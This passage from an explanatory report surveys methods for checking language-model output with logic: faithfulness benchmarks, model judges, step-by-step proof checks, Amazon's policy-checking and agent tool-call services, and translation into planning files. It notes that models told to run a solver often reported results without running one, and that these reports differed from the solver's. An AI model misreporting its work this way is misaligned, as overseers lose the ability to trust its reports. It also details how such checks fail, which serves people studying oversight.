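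### Matching phrases with code

Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, ask a model to link each phrase of the text to the Lean code that expresses it and to label each link as faithful or not. If a condition is missing from the code, its phrase is linked to nothing. The whole statement counts as unfaithful if any of its links is unfaithful, and the labels let a reviewer see where to look, which a single verdict on the statement would not.

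One example is an exercise from a linear algebra textbook that uses F for either the real or the complex numbers. ProofNet's formal version covers only complex vector spaces. The exercise itself doesn't mention F, so a reader can find the error only by knowing the convention, which the book introduces elsewhere. The experts who compiled ProofNet accepted this version, and later auditors corrected it.

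The FaithAlign benchmark has 460 items and 4,982 links, 750 of them unfaithful. Four experts spent about eight person-months annotating it. Of the eight models tested, GPT-6 Astra was the best at finding defects. Its verdicts on whole items were 93.1% accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective ones. That rate was 4.5% for items with two or more defects, which implies about 71% for items with one. When an item had two defects, it found exactly one 68% of the time, compared with an expected 48% if it detected each independently. Perhaps it tends to stop looking after finding the first.

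The overall verdicts can be used to reject bad translations. Repairing the translations is harder, because fixing the reported defect will often leave another in place. Asking the model again helps only somewhat, since on average models missed nearly two thirds of the defects in all three attempts.

Feng and colleagues also removed the surrounding definitions and conventions from 146 items. For 85 of these, the remaining text was not enough to tell whether the translation was faithful. Astra recognized this in only 28.2% of these cases and otherwise gave a definite verdict. When the researchers supplied context that fixed the meaning one way or the other, Astra almost always judged correctly. So a model's confident verdict on an isolated sentence is poor evidence, and an overseer should supply the definitions along with the sentence.

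### When a language model is the judge

All three methods use language models to check the work of language models. A model writes the back-translation, predicts which probes should follow, or labels the links. Somebody then has to check that model's output, and if another model does this, its output needs checking too.

The miniF2F audit shows how badly this can go. A translator called Herald came with an automated judge, which turns each formal statement back into English and asks a model whether it matches the problem. Ospanov and colleagues compared a language-model judge with people on half of the benchmark:

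| Translator | Attempts per problem | Accepted by the model | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | Up to 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | Up to 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

The judge was stricter than the people when there was one attempt per problem. With 128 attempts, it accepted at least one translation for almost every problem, although the share of faithful translations hardly rose. Even a low error rate can cause this. If a judge wrongly accepts 3% of unfaithful translations and the attempts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 128 unfaithful translations is about 98%. An overseer should therefore ask how many candidates a judge rejected before it accepted one.

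As with proof checkers, a second judge makes the regress fairly harmless if its errors are independent of the first judge's. But an ambiguity in the text can easily mislead both. Amazon compares several translations of the same text in a commercial product, and this method has the same weakness.

A judge's answer can also depend on its instructions. In the Texas experiment, the judge had instructions to examine the translation steps in order and stop at the first fault. GPT-5.2 blamed the first step for 84% of the failed traffic rules. When Amrollahi and colleagues asked it to consider all the steps together, that share fell to 9%.

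The regress is also harmless if each disagreement ends in a short question that a person can answer. For example, the solver's counterexample to the cyclist rule raises the question of whether the rule forbids riding along a lit street at night with a light on. Anyone who can read the rule can answer that without knowing any logic. Similarly, in the Annals audits, a model pointed to a specific flaw, such as the case of zero variables, and a mathematician could confirm it by hand.

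A judge that gives too many warnings is still useful for checking translations into logic, because a false warning takes a reviewer's time but doesn't let a bad statement through. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for six kinds of error in 92 problems. It found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right, so a reviewer would have to look at about four warnings for each real error.

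However, a person can only settle disagreements that come up. When the model dropped the exception from the cyclist rule, the two formal statements agreed, so there was nothing to ask the person. A reviewer could catch this error by making up test cases from the original rule, such as a cyclist without a light on a lit street, and checking what the formal statement implies for each. Someone who has read the original rule must write the cases, because a back-translation would not mention the exception.

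### Checking a model's reasoning step by step

Some researchers check each step of a model's written solution instead of formalizing the whole problem. In *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a program splits a mathematical solution into steps, and GPT-4o tries to write a Lean statement for each, with the earlier line as the assumption and the new line as the conclusion. An automated prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, then makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement. Every step ends in one of four states: it needed no check, GPT-4o could not formalize it, the prover proved it, or the prover failed.

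One example problem is to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. In the solution, the expression "becomes" 4 · 6 · 1. Taken literally, this is wrong, since n could be 9. GPT-4o translated it as the claim that the two expressions are equal modulo 7, and the prover proved it. This was clearly the intended meaning, but a translator that fills gaps this way could also correct a real mistake without anyone noticing.

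The prover succeeded on 81.2% of 30,809 such statements, with the lowest rate, 72.3%, in geometry. The 81.2% figure excludes steps that needed no check or that GPT-4o could not formalize. At that rate, even if every step had a formal statement and successes were independent, only about one in eight ten-step solutions would have all ten steps proved. Newer provers are much stronger and would probably raise that share, but they can't help with steps that have no formal statement.

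A step without a formal statement is unchecked, so someone has to read it. The statement may be missing because Lean lacks a convenient way to express the step, which is common in geometry and combinatorics, or because the translating model decided that the step only repeats or summarizes something. The second reason deserves particular suspicion, since a "summary" can contain a new claim. A failed proof may mean that the step is wrong, that the translation is wrong, or that the prover is not good enough.

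Because of this ambiguity, Liu and colleagues do not reject a solution when a step fails. They train a small neural network to turn the sequence of states into a score, combine that score with one from a conventional model that rates reasoning, and use the result to choose among five solutions. On 500 competition-style problems with solutions from Llama 3.1, this gave 60.0% correct answers, compared with 58.1% for the best conventional scorer alone. For GPT-4o the figures were 80.4% and 79.8%. The proofs add a modest signal but do not guarantee a correct answer, because a solution can have a proof for every step and still be wrong if it starts from a misreading of the problem.

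A later system, *FaithSieve* (2026), also scores how faithful each formal statement is and combines these scores with the proof results to locate the first wrong step.

### Assumptions that the text leaves out

Translation into logic can also make a model's answers worse. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025), five leading models translated questions for an SMT solver. The effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 34.8% on logical tasks to a loss of 44.5% on factual ones, probably because factual questions require the model to add knowledge that a logic puzzle would already include. A standard measure of the models' uncertainty, based on the probabilities of the words they produced, did not identify the bad translations. Combining several measures and declining to answer in doubtful cases removed between 14% and 100% of the errors.

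Contracts also rely on unstated assumptions. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, with co-authors at Stanford and elsewhere, used questions about real non-disclosure agreements. Each question asks whether a clause supports a conclusion, contradicts it or does neither. One clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. Many readers would conclude that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement, but this follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When the team relabelled the questions by strict logic, 71 conclusions lost the label "supported", and only 14 moved from "neither" to "supported".

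The experiment compared three methods: a model judged the text directly, a model translated the text into logic and reasoned over the translation itself, or the solver Z3 worked out the answer from the model's translation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63.1% of the time with the direct method, 83.0% when it reasoned over its own translation and 74.5% with Z3. For the other four models, Z3 was less accurate than the direct method. But with all five models, Z3 less often labelled an unsupported conclusion as supported. For Claude, this error fell from 20.3% to 3.9% of all questions. Lower overall accuracy is worth accepting for an overseer who mainly wants to avoid relying on unsupported conclusions.

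The models were instructed to run a solver when reasoning over their own translations. They often reported a result without running one, and the reported result differed from what Z3 returned. An overseer should therefore run the solver instead of relying on a model's report.

Z3 cannot protect against assumptions that the translator adds. The prompt asked the models to write out unstated assumptions. For a clause about returning materials, a model added permissions and a rule about which duties outlast the contract, neither of which was in the text. A person can remove such additions, but people don't always agree on which ones are legitimate. Two annotators gave the same label to 81% of the questions. A logician settled the rest, which were mostly disagreements about whether a clause was enough to support a conclusion.

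## Amazon's checks of chatbot answers against written policy

Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service from Amazon, translates a company's written policy into logical rules. It then translates each answer from the company's chatbot into logic and uses an SMT solver to test it against those rules. An airline could use it to check what its chatbot tells customers about refunds. The service became generally available in August 2025 as one of several safeguards for AI models on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), nearly all of them from AWS, described it that November in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A later revision, by An, Bayless and colleagues, reports how well it performed.

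### From a policy document to rules

In the first stage, a program splits the policy document into passages, and a language model picks out the statements in each passage that it can express in logic. For each statement, the model writes variables, such as "the flight operated", and rules that connect them. If a rule has a syntax error, the model is given the error and tries again. The program then combines the passages and merges variables with very similar descriptions, such as "the passenger travelled" and "the customer took the flight". If it leaves such a pair unmerged, later translations may use different variables for the same fact.

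The result is a specification for the chatbot's answers, and it can be long. The service extracted 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document.

A person can review the rules before the company uses them, but this is optional. The service warns reviewers about unused variables and contradictory rules, and it uses fixed templates to display each rule in English. The templates can't misstate a rule, whereas a language model's back-translation could in the round-trip test by Amrollahi and colleagues. Reviewers can also write sample questions with the verdicts they expect, or have the solver generate situations from the rules. The rules already determine the result for a generated situation, so if a reviewer disagrees with that result, the fault must be in the rules and not in the translation of the test.

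### A refund question and its verdict

An and colleagues tried the service on Ryanair's refund policy. In one test, a customer's flight operated, but the customer did not travel because the airline denied them boarding. The customer asks about a refund, and the chatbot answers that they are eligible. The second stage translates the conversation into premises and a conclusion:

| In the conversation | In logic | Role |
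|---|---|---|
| The flight operated | didFlightOperate | Premise |
| The customer did not travel | not didPassengerTravel | Premise |
| The airline denied boarding | flightDisruptionReason = DENIED_BOARDING | Premise |
| The customer can get a refund | isRefundEligible | Conclusion |

Two of the rules from the first stage apply:

1. If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, the passenger is not eligible for a refund.
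2. If the airline denied the passenger boarding, the passenger is eligible for a refund.

This customer is ineligible for a refund under rule 1 but eligible under rule 2. No such customer can exist under both rules, so the solver returns the verdict "Impossible" and lists the two rules.

The chatbot's answer was right. Ryanair's policy starts with a broad statement that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and it lists the exceptions later. The model had translated the statement and the exception without connecting them. If a reviewer adds the exception to rule 1, the same answer is "Valid".

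There are seven possible verdicts. The examples here are invented and assume that somebody has repaired rule 1:

| Verdict | When the service returns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises imply the answer | "The airline denied me boarding." Answer: you can get a refund |
| Invalid | The rules and premises imply that the answer is false | The same question. Answer: you can't get a refund |
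| Satisfiable | The answer could be true or false | "I didn't travel." Answer: you can't get a refund |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules or each other | "My flight operated, and it also didn't operate." |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | "My flight was late, so I left." (On the flight, or for home?) |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for the text | "Is there Wi-Fi on board?" |
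| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | An answer with hundreds of claims |

The solver is most useful when several conditions interact. In another example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The low-season fee is $37.50. With a 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, the visit costs $35.75, which is more than the senior has. But visitors can buy credits worth $1 for 60 cents each. Using credits reduces the discount to 25%, which raises the pre-tax cost to $38.125, but 15 credits cover $15 of that and cost $9. The total is then $32.125, or $35.34 with tax, so the senior can get in. The solver found this option and returned "Satisfiable". Two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, missed it and judged the chatbot's answer valid. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues,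 2026) uses a related method to check a model's reasoning step by step.

The solver's verdict still depends on the translation. Under the park's policy, tax applies to "the final expense", and the calculation applies it to the $32.125 that the senior actually spends. If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.125, the same purchase would cost $35.94, and the senior could not afford it.

### Agreement among three translations

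Three language models translate each conversation separately, and the solver compares what their translations mean, so differences in wording don't count. The confidence score for each pair of premises and conclusion is the share of the three translations that imply it. By default, all three must imply it. Otherwise the verdict is "Translation ambiguous", and the service shows two competing translations and a situation in which they differ.

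Suppose each model misreads 5% of answers. If their errors are independent, all three misread the same answer at most once in 8,000 cases. But a vague policy or a badly described variable can mislead all of them at once. If 40% of each model's errors are common to all three, the formula for proof checkers with shared errors gives

0.4 × 5% + (0.6 × 5%)³ ≈ 2%,

or one answer in 50.

The real results look more like the second case. In 558 tests with answers that were not valid, the service approved 27 (4.8%) when it used a single translation and 10 (1.8%) when three had to agree. If the translations' errors were independent, it would have approved fewer than 0.1 on average when three had to agree. Mistranslation may not explain all the wrong approvals, because all three translations use the same policy rules, which nobody had reviewed in this test, and translating an answer more times doesn't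 help if a rule is wrong.

Requiring agreement also made the service reject many more good answers. The number of valid answers it approved fell from 317 to 169.

### The evaluation and the 99% figure

These tests used ConditionalQA, a public collection of questions whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. An and colleagues took 391 questions about 59 documents, with answers by human annotators. They created further answers by removing conditions, reversing conclusions or merging contradictory answers. The final set had 377 valid answers and 186 that were not valid. They ran every test three times, which gave 1,689 decisions, and compared the service with other methods:

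| Method | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| Language-model judge, three calls agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| Language-model judge, one call with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% |
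| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 10.8% |
| FACTS Grounding, whole responses | 991 | 274 | 83.8% | 21.7% |

LINC also translates text into logic, but it could not produce a verdict in 696 cases. SelfCheckGPT checks for inconsistencies between several responses from a model, and FACTS Grounding uses a model to judge whether the source document supports the answer. The language-model judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a newer model might do better.

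Amazon's target was a soundness of at least 99%. In logic, a sound system never proves anything false, but An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the rate of wrong approvals across all decisions, including those in which the service approved nothing. The service approved 179 answers, and 10 of them (5.6%) were wrong. Its soundness was still 99.4%, because those 10 were divided by all its decisions and not only its approvals. It failed to confirm 962 of the 1,131 valid answers (85%).

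A checker that never approves anything has a soundness of 100%. If a checker approves everything, its soundness equals the chatbot's accuracy, so with a chatbot that is right 99% of the time, this useless checker also meets Amazon's target.

An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can score better on their measure by not approving answers, so they also report the share of valid answers it confirms. They chose the measure because their customers, whose chatbots handle thousands of requests a day, want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. That figure helps a company estimate how many complaints to expect. But An and colleagues also argue that, at 99.4% soundness, people need to review "Valid" answers less, and that decision should depend on the share of approvals that are wrong. In *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language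 Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling report two figures for their own checker that are more useful to an overseer, its precision (the share of approvals that are right) and its coverage.

The 5.6% is a rough estimate. Because every test ran three times, the ten wrong approvals could come from as few as four different answers. The share also depends on how good the chatbot is. A third of the answers in the test were not valid. If a chatbot were right nine times out of ten, and the service approved valid and other answers at the same rates as in the test, about 1.3% of the service's approvals would be wrong. That is much lower than the chatbot's 10% error rate, but it would apply only to the 14% of answers that the service approved.

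The paper's results don't support the accuracy AWS advertises. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses", but only soundness reaches 99% in the paper. The service's accuracy, the share of all its decisions that were right, was 42.4%, and it detected 14.9% of the correct responses.

### The audit record

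Every "Valid" verdict comes with the translated premises and conclusion, the rules that prove the conclusion, and a sample situation in which it holds. An "Invalid" verdict comes with the rules that the answer breaks. A reviewer can use these records to see how the service translated the question and to repeat the proof with a different theorem prover. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* also describes a report that links each rule to the sentences in the policy document that support it, so a reviewer who doesn't know logic can compare the two.

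The record also lists the parts of the conversation that the service could not translate, and a "Valid" verdict doesn't cover those parts. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the claim may pass the check.

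A chatbot can use the record to revise its answer. An and colleagues tested this on policies from six businesses, after people had reviewed the rules. The share of "Valid" answers rose from 9% to 46% over three rounds of revision, mainly because the chatbot added missing conditions. No answer that started as "Impossible" became "Valid", which makes sense if the fault is in the rules.

Repeated attempts give a wrong answer more chances to pass, but there is some evidence that the service rarely approves one as a result. The ConditionalQA tests include 14 questions that the source documents don't answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, the service had approved an answer to only one of them, while the four model-based judges had each approved answers to between 9 and 14.

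### Wrong rules

Unlike a mistranslated answer, which affects one conversation, a wrong rule affects every later answer that depends on it. If the model had missed the exception for denied boarding, a chatbot answer telling the customer that they could not get a refund would have followed from rule 1. The three translations could have agreed, the solver would have returned "Valid", and the record would have cited rule 1 as proof. Every customer in the same situation could have received the same wrong answer until somebody compared the rule with the policy. In the test, the mistake was visible only because the model had translated the exception as a separate rule, which conflicted with rule 1.

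On the other hand, one correction to a rule fixes all later answers, so reviewing the rules is worth a lot of effort. An and colleagues spent several hours of human work on Ryanair's policy and ran 62 tests before and after:

| | Valid answers approved (of 44) | Other answers approved (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Without review | 11 | 2 |
| With review | 20 | 0 |

Review nearly doubled the number of approvals and eliminated the incorrect ones. But the reviewers had set aside only about a third of the tests, so they may have fitted the rules to the rest. Twenty approvals are also too few to show that errors are rare. Even if 10% of approvals were wrong, 20 in a row would be correct about one time in eight.

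The policy document left some questions unanswered. Under the policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but the document doesn't specify whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight. A translator has to choose one reading, and only the airline can say which it meant.

AWS has since automated part of the repair. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a tool that works out what changes a policy needs to pass the company's own tests. This saves work, but a rule that no test covers can stay wrong. If the expected answer in a test is wrong, the tool may also change a correct rule to match it.

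### Evidence from outside Amazon and the service today

Amazon's researchers both built and evaluated the service. Their modified version of ConditionalQA is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the main test, although any customer can try the service on their own policies. An and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in their mechanically altered answers may not resemble those real chatbots make. The non-disclosure agreement study by Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off for most models, with fewer wrong approvals but lower accuracy, though it did not test Amazon's product.

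According to the AWS documentation, the service works only in English and needs the complete answer before it can start. It reports its verdict but doesn't block answers, so the customer's own software has to decide what to do with one that isn't "Valid". Checking an answer takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. Amazon's logistics division uses the service to review proposals for installing electric-vehicle chargers, and AWS says human experts remain at the centre of every decision.

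In December 2026 AWS announced a related service, Greenlight, for AI agents that act on a company's systems. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that Greenlight checks each "tool call", such as a request to a database, and blocks those that violate an approved policy. The check runs outside the agent's software, so the agent can't change or bypass the policy.

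Agents need a stricter standard than chatbots because they take many steps, as Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said at the launch (Mzekandaba 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). With an error rate of 0.1% per step, an agent completes 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time. The 99% soundness target would be far too low for such a task. If 1% of decisions were wrong approvals and the errors were independent, a task with 100 checked steps would have a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong approval.

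Greenlight should make fewer translation errors at each step, because a tool call is already structured and needs less interpretation than a chatbot's sentence. But a language model still drafts the policies from the company's documents. Greenlight uses logic to find conflicts between the rules, and staff can see which recorded tool calls a change would have blocked before they approve it. This can reveal that a rule is too strict, if it would have blocked work the company wants done. A missing rule is harder to notice this way if no agent has yet done what the rule should forbid.

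## Planning problems translated for a symbolic planner

Amazon's services check one answer or one tool call at a time. A plan is harder to check because every action changes what is possible next. Symbolic planners, which date from the early 1970s, are conventional programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. They need a formal description of the task, usually in PDDL. Few people can write one, so researchers have language models do it.

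A PDDL description consists of two files. The domain file lists the kinds of facts that can hold and the available actions, each with preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects (what the action changes). The problem file describes a single task by listing its objects, the facts at the start and the goal. The same domain file can be used with any number of problem files.

### A goal with a missing condition

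In Blocksworld, a standard test domain, a robot arm moves blocks around on a table. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use a version with four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table, nothing is on X, the arm is empty | The arm holds X |
| Put down X | The arm holds X | X is on the table, the arm is empty |
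| Stack X on Y | The arm holds X, nothing is on Y | X is on Y, the arm is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, nothing is on X, the arm is empty | The arm holds X, nothing is on Y |

Suppose blocks A, B and C are all on the table, and a user asks for A on B and B on C. A faithful goal has two conditions, (on a b) and (on b c), but the model writes only (on a b). The planner then finds a two-step plan, which is to pick up A and stack it on B.

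Both steps are allowed and A is on B at the end, so the validator accepts the plan, and the user gets a tower of two blocks instead of three. A correct plan would have taken four steps, starting with B. Finishing the tower now takes six more steps, because the arm has to take A off again before it can lift B.

The planner and the validator both worked properly, but they read the same problem file, so neither could detect that a condition was missing. Leaving out a goal condition makes a problem easier, as with the weakened version of Goldbach's conjecture that Lean accepted. Leaving out an initial fact often makes it harder. If the model omits the fact that the arm is empty, no action is possible, and the planner reports that there is no plan.

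### Models as translators and models as planners

There are two main ways to combine a language model with planning software. In LLM+P, which Bo Liu, Peter Stone and others proposed in 2023, the model only translates. It receives a finished domain file and an example of a translated problem, then writes the problem file for a new task. A symbolic planner then finds the plan.

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed the other design, LLM-Modulo, in 2024. The model proposes the plan itself, external critics check it, and the model tries again if a critic rejects it. The most important critics are sound, meaning they never approve a plan that breaks the rules they check. VAL, a widely used plan validator, can serve as one. The critics are external because models are bad at evaluating their own plans. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a model's self-criticism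 made its plans worse, while a sound external verifier improved them.

The validator adds little in LLM+P, because a working planner only produces plans that are valid for the file it was given, so errors are likely to come from the file. LLM-Modulo relies more on the validator, which has to catch mistakes in a plan written by the model. An expert can write both files in advance, so the model can't change what counts as success. If the model writes the problem file as well, the three-block mistake can happen here too.

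### Testing whether two problem files describe the same task

A planner can solve a translated problem that describes the wrong task, yet researchers used to count a translation as correct if a planner could solve it. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Brown University, contains 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and problem files generated from templates. Some descriptions list every fact, such as "b1 is on the table". Others are abstract, such as an instruction to turn every stack of blocks upside down. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, wrote problem files that a parser could read in 96.1% of cases and that had a valid plan in 94.4%, but the files described the right task in only 24.8%.

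To obtain the last figure, Zuo and colleagues had to decide whether two problem files describe the same task. Comparing the text does not work, because equivalent files may name objects differently or list facts in a different order. A goal may also leave out facts that follow from the rest. In the three-block example, A on B and B on C can both be true only if C is on the table, nothing is on A and the arm is empty. A goal that lists all five conditions is therefore equivalent to one that lists only the first two.

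Their test has four steps:

1. A program turns each file's initial facts into one graph and its goal into another. Every object and every fact is a node, and lines connect each fact to its objects. Labels on the lines record the order of the objects, so that "A on B" differs from "B on A".
2. The program adds to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached.
3. It joins the two graphs of each file at the objects they share.
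4. It looks for a way to pair the objects of one file with those of the other so that the joined graphs become identical. If there is one, the files are equivalent.

The goal with the missing condition fails this test. If the file requires only A on B, C could be on the table, in the arm, under B or on top of A. The program therefore can't add "B on C" in step 2, and the graphs differ. Some instructions, such as "make a tower of height 3", don't specify which blocks to use. For these, the program compares the initial graphs and the goal graphs separately and accepts any choice of blocks.

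Zuo and colleagues proved that the test gives the right answer, and it takes about 12 milliseconds per pair. But step 2 needs special code for each domain, and they wrote it for only three. The test also needs a correct reference file, so it can grade a translator on a benchmark but can't check the translation of a user's new request.

Some of GPT-4o's errors did not come from misunderstanding the task. The benchmark's domain files for Blocksworld and Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, do not divide objects into types. The models kept declaring types anyway, probably because many public versions of these domains have them. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake.

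### Accepted files and reference files in 2026

Models are much better at this today. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which a model writes the problem file and can repair it up to twice. The system accepts a file if a parser can read it, it uses the domain's vocabulary correctly, a planner finds a plan, the plan passes validation by VAL, and a language model acting as critic judges the file faithful to the text. None of these checks uses a reference file.

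Afterwards, the researchers compared each file with a reference by a strict standard. Apart from the names of objects, the two had to contain exactly the same objects, initial facts, goal conditions and quantity to optimize. The appendix gives results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each on about 60 problems per test set. These are the figures without an example translation in the prompt:

| Test set | GPT-5.5: accepted | GPT-5.5: matched | Opus 4.7: accepted | Opus 4.7: matched |
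|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium (three domains) | 100% | 81.4% | 100% | 76.7% |
| AutoPlanBench, same three domains | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 100% |
| AutoPlanBench, three other domains | 100% | 66.7% | 93.2% | 61.0% |
| Problems with numbers or durations (PDDL 2.1) | 98.3% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 25.0% |

A file that differs from the reference is not always wrong, so the gap in the last row may be less serious than it looks. The Planetarium problems show this, because the equivalence test works for them. Fourteen of Opus's 60 files did not match the reference, but all 60 were equivalent to it. Of GPT-5.5's 59 files, 11 did not match. Seven of those mismatches were harmless, but the other four files, all of which the system had accepted, described a different task.

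No equivalence test exists for the other three AutoPlanBench domains, but many of the mismatches there were probably differences in convention. When the researchers added one example from the same domain to the prompt, GPT-5.5's share of matches rose from 66.7% to 98.3%. An example shows the usual style of the reference files, which the model can then copy.

An example helped far less on the problems with numbers or durations. GPT-5.5 reached 13.3%, and Opus fell to 21.7%. Some of the remaining mismatches may also be harmless, but Rosa and colleagues describe typical faults that do change the task, such as missing numerical values or no quantity to optimize. In one problem, a planetary rover had to deliver a soil sample with as few recharges as possible. The generated file required the delivery but did not mention minimizing recharges, so the planner could return a plan with any number of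 recharges and VAL would accept it.

The critic is meant to catch such omissions, but it accepted the rover file. The researchers read 24 of its verdicts from their main experiment, which used the older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and agreed with 13. Three of the 12 files it accepted were unfaithful, and eight of the 12 it rejected were faithful. In one rejected file, a crate was "clear" and also stood on another crate. The critic called this a contradiction, but "clear" only means that nothing is on top. A newer critic would probably do better. However, the prompt tells the critic to accept a file that passes all the automatic checks unless it can name a concrete error, which makes it less likely to reject a file that a planner can solve.

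### Repairing a file until a planner can solve it

Automatic repair also favours files that a planner can solve. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present NL-PDDL-Bench, a collection of about 460,000 solvable problems in 13 domains, with English descriptions written from templates. They trained small models on such problems, then let them revise a failed file up to five times using error messages from the validator and the planner. For Llama 3.1 8B, training and repair together raised the share of readable files that a planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.7%, and nearly all of the gain came from training.

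Jiang and colleagues describe a delivery problem in which the model has left out a road between two places, so no truck can reach the destination and the planner fails. The planner's message points to the missing connection, and the model adds the road. This repair is correct if the text mentions that road. But the model could also make the problem solvable by inventing a road or deleting the delivery from the goal, and the repair process stops as soon as the planner succeeds. The process would never begin for the three-block problem, because the planner can solve the faulty file at once.

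In the experiments by Rosa and colleagues, repair sometimes made files less similar to the reference. For GPT-4.1 mini on the three other AutoPlanBench domains, the share of accepted files rose from 40.0% to 41.7% during repair, while the share of matches fell from 66.7% to 56.7%. Harmless rewording may explain some of the lost matches. But an overseer should still compare the repaired file with the original text, because any earlier check covered the file before it was repaired.

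Jiang and colleagues also compare the planner's result on the generated file with its result on the reference file, which is a better test of faithfulness. After training and repair, the two results agreed for 81.2% of the problems. Agreement normally requires similar plans of similar length, but the measure also counts cases where the planner fails on both files. The three-block error would usually fail this comparison, because its plan has two steps and the correct plan has four.

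### Translating only the goal

A model has fewer chances to make mistakes if it writes only part of the description. At Filuta AI, a company that uses planning to test video games, experts write one domain file per game, and the initial facts are read directly from the game. The model only translates the tester's goal. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested this approach with six models from 2025 on 90 goals written by the company's staff, most of whom had never used PDDL. The models' accuracy ranged from 92% to 96%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring highest. An expert read every translation that differed from the reference goals, so harmless differences did not count as errors.

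Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given domain, and the right answer was to say so. For example, "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun" could not be expressed because the domain file cannot record which weapon eliminated whom. A model that wrote a goal anyway could require only that the bot be eliminated. The planner might then use a pistol, and the test would pass without testing the shotgun. Across the six models, 18 of 270 answers gave a goal where none was possible. The models also refused a goal that could be expressed nine times. They wrote many more unwanted goals with an early version of the prompt, before the researchers added reasons why a goal might be impossible to express.

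Even the experts' labels are debatable. The experts counted "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as expressible. A PDDL goal can require 40,000 resources, but speed has to go into a separate instruction on what to minimize. Here the model wrote only the goal, which left out "as fast as possible", and an overseer would have to know whether the tester cared about speed.

### Errors in the action descriptions

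Experts wrote the domain files in all these experiments. If a model writes the domain file too, it can describe the actions incorrectly, and the planner will then use the wrong rules. Suppose the description of "pick up" omits the condition that nothing is on the block. Block A is on block B, and the user wants B on block C. The planner produces a plan in which the arm pulls B out from under A and stacks it on C. The plan is valid under the faulty description, but a real arm would knock A over.

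| Fault in the description | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing initial fact | The file omits that the arm is empty | No plan |
| Missing goal condition | The file omits B on C | Valid plan that does the wrong thing |
| False initial fact | The file leaves out a block that stands on A | Valid plan that fails when the arm lifts A |
| Missing precondition | Any block on the table can be picked up | Valid plan that topples a tower |
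| Extra precondition | The arm can lift only red blocks | No plan, or an unnecessary detour |

In the terms used for proofs, a missing goal condition is an error in the statement (S), and someone who knows what the user wants can find it by reading the goal. A missing precondition is an error about the world (W), and finding it takes knowledge of how the arm and the blocks behave. A missing precondition also affects every later task that uses the same domain file, just as a wrong refund rule affected every customer in the same situation.

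Whether a plan is valid depends on how the actions are described, as the introductory example in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) shows by accident. Three blocks are on the table, the goal is A on B, and the paper gives the shortest plan as a single step, stacking A on B. This is right only if "stack" can lift a block from the table. With the four actions above, the plan is invalid because the arm has to pick up A first.

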